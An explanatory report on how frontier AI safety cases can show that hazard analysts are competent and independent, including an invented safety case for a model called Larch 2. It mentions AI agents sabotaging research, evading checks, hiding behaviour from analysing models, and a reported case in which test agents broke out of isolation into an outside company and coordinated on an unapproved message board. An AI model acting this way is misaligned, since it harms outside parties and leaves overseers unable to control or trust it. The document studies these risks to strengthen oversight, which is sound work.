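Since March 2026 some evaluators have worked inside developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving outside evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. These evaluators still work for their own employer, whereas the National Academies used "embedded" for a closer arrangement.

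The two embedded assessments so far were small. The table compares them with the DeepMind review.

| Check | People | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind's safety case | Six | About four person-months | Published documents, and a clarification of the top-level claim |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One | Three weeks | Some of the internal systems that monitor AI agents |
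| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team | Six days on site | No queries to the model concerned, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |

None of the three had both ample time and deep access. The DeepMind reviewers put in about five times as many working days as METR's evaluator at Anthropic, but they saw almost no non-public information. The visit to OpenAI followed a security incident, and the evaluators had planned only two days. OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. The terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

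The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators, in Anthropic's case with ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and editorial control for the evaluators. They recognise that evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may grow close to them. Their remedies include rotating the evaluators, imposing a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor, and having off-site colleagues review the findings.

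A long stay could also help evaluators identify hazards. By talking to staff and following up surprises, they may find dangers outside their terms of reference, and Charnock and colleagues hope that wider assessments will reveal more of these. The work at Anthropic covered a narrow range of internal activity, and the work at OpenAI concerned one incident. A developer that cites either should state how limited the work was, because "independent evaluators spent three weeks in our offices" could easily suggest that they had looked for hazards throughout the company.

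### What rules and proposals ask of outsiders

Rules are also starting to require outside checks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues). Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of their compliance with its requirements. One of these is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

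Model evaluations and compliance audits usually start from risks that someone else has chosen. An evaluator under the EU code could test a model's knowledge of chemistry very well without asking what else might go wrong. An auditor in Illinois could truthfully report that a developer complies with the law even if the developer's framework omits a hazard. A safety case that cites an evaluation or audit therefore also needs evidence about the people who identified the hazards.

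The phrase "adequately qualified" refers to competence, but on its own it is no easier to disprove than "suitably qualified" was for the P4 team. The audit clause in SB 315 requires independence but does not mention competence.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, sets specific requirements for independence. An evaluator's pay must not depend on the results. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and be free to choose their own methods. A reader can check the rule on pay against the evaluator's contract, so meeting that rule supports a claim of independence better than just calling the evaluator "independent".

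Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system for auditing frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

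The levels mainly describe how much auditors can see and how much they take on trust. They don't measure the auditors' ability to notice what is missing. An AAL-2 audit would give auditors who have never identified a hazard more documents to read, but they could still overlook hazards in them.

On independence, the proposal covers several of the ties that a safety case might need to rule out.

| Tie | Proposed term | Difficulty in frontier AI |
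|---|---|---|
| Shares | Lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company and disclose indirect conflicts, and everyone else on the audit discloses any equity | Many experts own such shares, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell them quickly |
| Fees | No client provides a material share of the audit firm's income | There are few frontier developers to share the cost |
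| Past and future jobs | A cooling-off period applies to moves in both directions between auditor and developer | Long periods would exclude much of a small pool of experts |
| Other services | Audit firms keep consulting strictly separate from auditing | Firms that only audit may depend on fewer clients |

Other fields typically limit the fees a firm may earn from one client to 10 or 15 per cent of its annual total. A firm that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get nearly 17 per cent from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the 15 per cent limit, and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. They prefer payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, and want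 progress towards these by the end of 2026.

The proposal's terms on competence are much less exact. It requires auditors to have "deep expertise" in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialist knowledge for subjects such as biological weapons, but doesn't say how deep the expertise must be or how to test it. It recommends an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialists, which could eventually supply a definition. Certificates in functional safety do not measure competence, so the value of these new certificates would depend largely on whether candidates had to find hazards or only pass an exam about them.

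Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would have to follow its terms or might win work because of them. They probably know better than most people what an audit requires, but they also have an interest in where the rules set the limits on fees and shares.

The shortage of experts makes it hard to find analysts who are both competent and independent. Ziosi and colleagues report that the ability to conduct rigorous outside evaluations is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. They also report that risk management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to secure it. Strict rules about owning shares in a developer or having worked for one could disqualify many of the people who know these systems best. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees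 work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without those ties. The lead auditor would then need to know enough to notice when a subcontractor has left something out.

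## Building the claim for a frontier AI system

The P4's writer could compare the HAZOP leader's earlier hazard lists with what later went wrong on three similar pumps. A writer has less of this evidence for a frontier model because there are few comparable systems and most have been in use for months rather than decades. Companies also often keep their incident records private, so the hazards an analyst missed may never become known.

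The system also changes while people are analysing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that such a safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to build. A model that understands its surroundings better is more useful to staff but also better able to evade their checks. A list that fitted the version analysts saw in January may not fit the version staff receive in March.

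Experts also disagree about which hazards matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. Some respondents found it hard to imagine a global catastrophe without AI, because they thought AI was entangled with every route to one. Others saw large risks that had little to do with AI. Teams drawn from these two groups would probably list different hazards, and neither group has a long enough track record to show which is right.

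### How well experts have foreseen AI progress

Researchers have some measurements of how well experts forecast AI, mostly for dates and test scores. The largest comparison comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of those questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

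| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

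All four results stem from the same advances in language models, so they amount to less than four separate failures. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

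Feedback may improve analysts' judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn good judgement where they get prompt and regular feedback.

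In biology, experts have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

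Experts then overestimated how much AI would help beginners do the laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet completed three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 per cent. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate at 40 per cent, and the superforecasters were the most accurate at 16 per cent. The groups of forecasters were small, with only 17 virologists, so their ranking might not hold in a larger survey. Even so, an expert who underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory could not have corrected both errors by shifting every forecast in the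 same direction.

More recent forecasts have also dated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model then managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had appeared within 18 days.

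A wrong forecast can also result from the question's wording. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of the institute's regular survey of experts, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a large cash prize, by 2027. About a year later OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. But many experts who gave low forecasts had pointed to the rule that a prize cannot be awarded until at least two years after publication, so they may have thought a solution more likely than their figures suggest.

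### From forecasts to hazards

As in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, the experts answered questions written by somebody else, so these scores don't measure whether an expert would think of a hazard unprompted. The forecasting record is more relevant to how a team treats a hazard it has already thought of. Teams often leave out hazards they consider not credible, and for a frontier model the usual reason is that the model can't yet do what the hazard requires. That judgement is a forecast of the kind that experts have got wrong. A team that relied on the median expert in early 2025 might have dropped the virology hazard as five years away when it was weeks or months away. It is safer to keep the hazard on the list and record which measurement shows that the model lacks the ability, so that somebody repeats the measurement on every new version.

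A developer cannot settle disputes about hazards by asking the best forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Until there is a better way to settle these disputes, a team needs members who disagree about the main dangers, and its minutes should record where they disagreed.

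### When an AI does part of the analysis

A developer with few qualified analysts will be tempted to let an AI write the first draft of the hazard list. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a model of when this helps. It divides the competence of a safety engineer into five dimensions:

- Domain knowledge: how the system works and how failures spread through it.
- Standards expertise: what the safety standards and regulators require.
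- Operational experience: how such systems actually fail in use.
- Contextual understanding: how the same failure can be harmless in one place and deadly in another.
- Judgement: a sense of how likely and how severe a hazard is, learned by comparing past predictions with results.

Siddique's main example is a robot that cares for old people. An unexpected arm movement is minor in a supervised factory cell, but critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. An AI that has read a lot about robots might list collisions and mechanical faults but miss how a confused person could behave around the machine. Siddique thinks current AI is strongest on standards and documents and weakest on the last three dimensions, which people learn from consequences. He leaves open whether AI can acquire them.

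The model defines the quality of an analysis as the share of real hazards it finds. Nobody can calculate this share for an actual system, but the definition makes it possible to compare ways of working. According to Siddique, the most common arrangement is for the AI to write a draft and a human to review it. In another, a human and an AI each list hazards without seeing the other's list, and a lead analyst merges the two.

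Reviewing an AI's draft hazard list can weaken the human's own search in four ways. The draft frames the problem, so hazards outside its categories become harder to think of. Checking the entries takes time that the reviewer could have spent looking for new ones. A reviewer who finds a hazard the AI left out may doubt the finding. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may cut the time for the whole analysis. Having the human and the AI write separate lists avoids the first three problems because the human has no draft to read while searching.

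### A worked example: 70 per cent and 50 per cent

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. A human working alone would find 70 of them and an AI working alone would find 50. If their misses are unrelated, the AI also misses half of the 30 that the human misses, so the merged list lacks 15 hazards and contains 85:

1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.85.

Suppose that neither the human nor the AI can find 20 of the 100 hazards, perhaps because the AI learned from the same books and reports as the human. The human still finds 70 and the AI 50, but all from the other 80. The human misses one in eight of those 80 and the AI misses three in eight, so together they miss about 4. The merged list contains about 76 hazards, which means the AI adds about 6 to the human's list instead of 15. It would add none if the human had already found all 50 of the hazards it found.

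Reviewing a draft can do more harm than that. For one reviewer, Siddique's formula is

share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *h*,

where *a* is the AI's share, *h* is the share the human would find alone, and *r* is the fraction of the human's ability that survives reading the draft. Siddique multiplies four figures to get *r*: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for doubt and 0.6 for lost time, or about 0.10 in all. The pair then finds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.7, or about 54 per cent. The human would have done better without the AI.

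| Way of working | Hazards found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 |
| Separate lists, unrelated misses | 85 |
| Separate lists, 20 hazards that neither can see | 76 |
| Human lists first, then the AI looks for gaps | 77 |
| Human reviews the AI's draft | 54 |

The fourth row uses another of Siddique's arrangements. He assumes that the human accepts 70 per cent of the AI's good suggestions and that seeing the human's list reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30 per cent. This arrangement takes less work than two full analyses, and the result can't fall below the human's own 70 as long as nobody shortens the human's search.

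The 54 depends on figures that nobody has measured in safety engineering. The 0.3 for attention comes from Siddique's estimate that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the draft. The other three figures are also illustrative, as he acknowledges, and he calls for experiments. The figure for attention is probably too low, because it assumes that a reviewer with 30 per cent of the usual search time finds 30 per cent as much, whereas people tend to find the obvious hazards early. The break-even point is more useful because it can be calculated without these estimates. With a human at 70 per cent and an AI at 50, the reviewer must keep at least 57 per cent of normal ability for the review to match the human working alone.

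Siddique's published results need two corrections. He compares 88 per cent for separate lists with 68 per cent for review, but the first figure uses three humans and the second uses one. With one human in each, his formulas give 84 and 68 per cent, so separate lists still do better, by 16 points instead of 20. He also states that, for an analyst who finds 85 per cent of hazards alone, reviewing an AI's draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74 per cent. His formula gives 84 per cent, which strengthens his warning about reviewing drafts.

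### What measurements of AI analysts exist

Siddique cites several tests of hazard analysis done by AI. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a language model's responses. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 suggested for an STPA needed correction by an expert. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP and judged only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios valid.

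These results date from 2023 to 2025 and describe models far weaker than today's. They also mostly measure how many of the AI's entries were good, while Siddique's model defines quality as how many of the real hazards the AI found. An AI could therefore score well on the first measure by writing ten flawless entries, even if it missed ninety hazards. A developer that wants to rely on an AI analyst should give the current version the same seeded test as the human team, using hazards absent from its training data.

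Skill at forecasting cannot replace such a test. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still have to learn how far AI forecasters' success extends beyond traditional questions. Listing the hazards of a new system is very different from answering a question with a fixed set of answers.

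Unlike an insulin pump, a frontier AI system may be analysed by a closely related model. Two models from one developer probably share much of their training, so they may overlook the same things. If the new model has learned to hide some kinds of behaviour, an older one might have learned to hide them too, and so leave them off its list. The safety case should therefore name any AI that helped with the analysis, and at least one of the separate lists should come from another developer's model or from people working without AI.

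### A claim for Larch 2

The following claim is new, and the model, developer and details are all invented. The developer's 600 research staff use the model, Larch 2, to write code and run experiments. Up to 300 copies work at once as agents in test environments with no live internet access. The developer doesn't offer the model to customers.

The safety argument has the same shape as the P4's. In GSN it reads as follows:

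- Goal: "Use of Larch 2 by the 600 research staff from 1 February to 31 July 2027 is acceptably safe."
- Context: a description of the system, which covers the model version, the agents' software, memory, tools and permissions, and the staff who may use them.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard on the list.
- Context: the hazard list of 15 January 2027.
- Assurance claim point: a mark on the line between the strategy and the hazard list, leading to a confidence argument for the list.

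The description of the system needs this much detail because no one can judge whether a team was competent to analyse a system without knowing what it was. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, for example, could not tell whether "AI model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Claims about people form one branch of the confidence argument, and other branches cover the method and the comparison with past incidents. Together they would support the claim that the developer has identified all the major areas of risk. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) leave this claim undeveloped in their template for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They expect developers to support it mainly with outside assessments, and perhaps with a standard hazard analysis.

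The top claim of the people branch is "On 15 January 2027, the four people who drew up the Larch 2 hazard list had direct experience in three of its seven hazard areas, related experience in three, and no experience in the seventh." Direct experience in an area means having investigated a real incident in that area or analysed another system for hazards in it.

| Hazard area | Safety engineer | Security engineer | Agent engineer | Alignment researcher | Gap |
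|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test attack an outside system | None | Direct | Related | Related | No |
| An agent damages live services by mistake | Direct | None | Direct | None | No |
| An outsider steals the model | None | Direct | None | None | Depends on one person |
| An agent secretly sabotages code or research | None | Related | None | Related | Nobody has investigated a real case |
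| Agents coordinate in ways nobody planned | None | None | Related | None | Nobody has investigated a real case |
| Staff come to trust the model and check it less | Related | None | None | None | Experience is from aircraft, not AI |
| An employee uses the model to develop a biological weapon | None | None | None | None | Nobody has any experience |

The table shows that half of the team's expertise is second-hand, which a summary such as "expertise across six of seven areas" would hide. Because of the gap in the bottom row, the developer blocks biological work with Larch 2 until a biosecurity specialist has joined the analysis.

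The table can't show an area that nobody thought to include. For example, it has no row for an employee who misuses a model that is working against its developer. The DeepMind reviewers noticed that the company's framework treated misuse and misalignment as separate categories, with no place for cases that combine them. The outside checker should therefore write her own list of areas before she sees the table.

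Six sub-claims sit under the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | It would be false if |
|---|---|---|
| Each person had the experience shown in the table of roles | Assessment records, and a colleague from each earlier project who confirms the person's part in it | Someone listed as "direct" had only read about a case |
| In December 2026, the team found 21 of 30 hazards withheld from the documents of Larch 1, an earlier model | The withheld list, the team's list and two markers' scores | Anyone on the team had seen the answers |
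| Between 30 November and 15 January, the team analysed the release version with its actual tools and permissions | Access logs, version numbers and minutes | The developer added a tool after the analysis |
| Two pairs of analysts and an AI from another developer each wrote a list before seeing the others' | Three files with dates that the analysts could not alter | One pair had read the AI's list first |
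| Every hazard on those three lists is in the final list or in a log of rejected hazards, with a reason and a name | The three lists, the final list and the log | A hazard appears in neither place |
| The outside checker wrote her own list first, holds no shares in the developer and has a fixed fee | Her dated list, a declaration and the contract | Part of the fee depended on the release date |

The seeded test gives a detection rate of 70 per cent, but with only 30 hazards the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 85 per cent.

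### The gaps that remain

Even if all six sub-claims are true, the confidence argument has to deal with several assurance deficits.

| Deficit | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld hazards came from Larch 1, which had fewer tools | Add hazards from other developers' incident reports to the next test | No test contains a hazard that nobody has found |
| All four analysts have spent most of their careers with similar models | Add someone who has investigated accidents in another industry | The AI analyst learned from much the same public writing |
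| The developer pays the outside checker | Let the board's safety committee choose her and agree the fee in advance | She may still want to be hired again |
| The team may have missed a way for agents to cause harm | Limit permissions, keep the agents off the internet and test an emergency stop | The limits protect only where they work |

The last row is the nearest equivalent to the cap on the P4's hourly dose. Limits on what agents can reach may prevent harm from a hazard that nobody listed, but they are less dependable than a hardware limit on a pump because agents can look for ways around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. A writer who uses isolation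 to excuse a gap in the hazard list needs evidence that somebody has tried hard to break the isolation.

The finished claim gives a reader grounds to think that the hazard list contains most hazards of the kinds these people know, and a rough idea of how many they tend to miss. It doesn't show that the list is complete, and it offers no estimate for kinds of hazard that neither the team, the AI nor the checker could imagine. Other parts of the safety case must settle whether the controls work and whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

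### When to withdraw the claim

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Goemans and colleagues likewise accept that developers may not foresee new kinds of cyberattack, and ask for evidence that the developer monitors for them, revises the safety case and can respond effectively. A competence claim needs the same treatment. For Larch 2, the developer would withdraw it if:

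- staff retrain the model, or give it a tool, a permission or a form of memory that the team did not analyse;
- the length of task that the model completes with 80 per cent success reaches twice the figure the team worked with;
- any developer discloses an incident that could happen with Larch 2 and that matches nothing on the list;
- somebody finds that a hazard disappeared between the separate lists and the final one;
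- 31 July 2027 arrives without a new analysis.

The trigger for task length is a measurement and not a date because experts have been poor at predicting dates.

Withdrawal has to have a consequence, or managers will treat it as a paperwork problem. The developer could agree in advance that staff will lose access to the affected tools the same day, and that only the safety committee can restore it. After even one unlisted incident, the list no longer supports the safety argument until somebody has worked out what else the team may have missed for the same reason. The incident doesn't prove that the team was incompetent, since even an excellent team will miss something.

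### Testing the list against later incidents

A seeded test uses hazards that somebody already knows. To find out whether a team can anticipate something new, the developer can freeze the hazard list and score it against incidents that come to light afterwards. For Larch 2, the test would run as follows:

1. On 15 January 2027, the team gives a copy of the final list to the outside checker, who keeps it unchanged.
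2. On the same day, the checker writes down which incidents will count, where she will look for them and what will count as a match.
3. For six months, she collects every qualifying incident that any developer, regulator or evaluator discloses. She leaves out any that a team member already knew about privately.
4. Two markers who did not work on the list compare each incident with it separately.
5. They score a second, simple list in the same way, such as one that an AI wrote in an hour from public information available on 15 January.

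To be useful, a match between an entry and an incident should cover who or what acts, how it gets the access it needs and what harm follows. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, respondents named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster. An entry that says only "cyberattack" loosely matches the break-in, but it would not have led anyone to check whether agents in a test could reach another company's computers. Goemans and colleagues describe a cyber risk by its attacker, method and target. In their example the AI helps a human attacker, whereas in July the agents themselves were the attackers. The markers can record looser matches separately.

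The same survey shows why the checker must fix the rules in advance. One of its questions was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models had already been released. A team that could choose its definition after the event would probably have claimed a success.

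Similar incidents should be counted as one. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. If each company were counted separately, a team that had listed this one hazard would score four out of four and appear to have foreseen four different hazards.

Suppose the checker finds 12 kinds of incident, and the Larch 2 list matches 7. The score is 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 28 to 85 per cent. If the simple list matches 5, the analysts' months of work have gained only two more matches, which would not be visible from the score alone. Most developers would find that disappointing, but individuals in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat simple rules. The markers should also note how long each list is, because a list of a thousand vague entries will match almost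 anything.

Scoring the list against incidents from before 15 January would be much easier but would prove very little. Everyone on the team had heard of the Hugging Face break-in by then, so even a bad team would list it. The same entry on a list dated 1 June 2026 would be evidence of foresight. An AI analyst may have read about the incident in training or be able to look it up, so the developer can test it on old incidents only if its training data ended before those incidents became public and it has no internet access.

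Six months of incidents is still a biased sample, because companies choose much of what they disclose and rare disasters will probably not happen within the period. Also, if the team foresees a hazard and the developer prevents it, no incident occurs at that developer and the team scores no point, which is a good reason to count incidents at other companies.

The result will also come late. By 15 July 2027 the developer may have replaced Larch 2 with a stronger model, and a poor score cannot undo any harm Larch 2 has already done. The score will then mainly be evidence about the team for the next safety case. If two of the four analysts have left by then, the writer has to say so beside the score.
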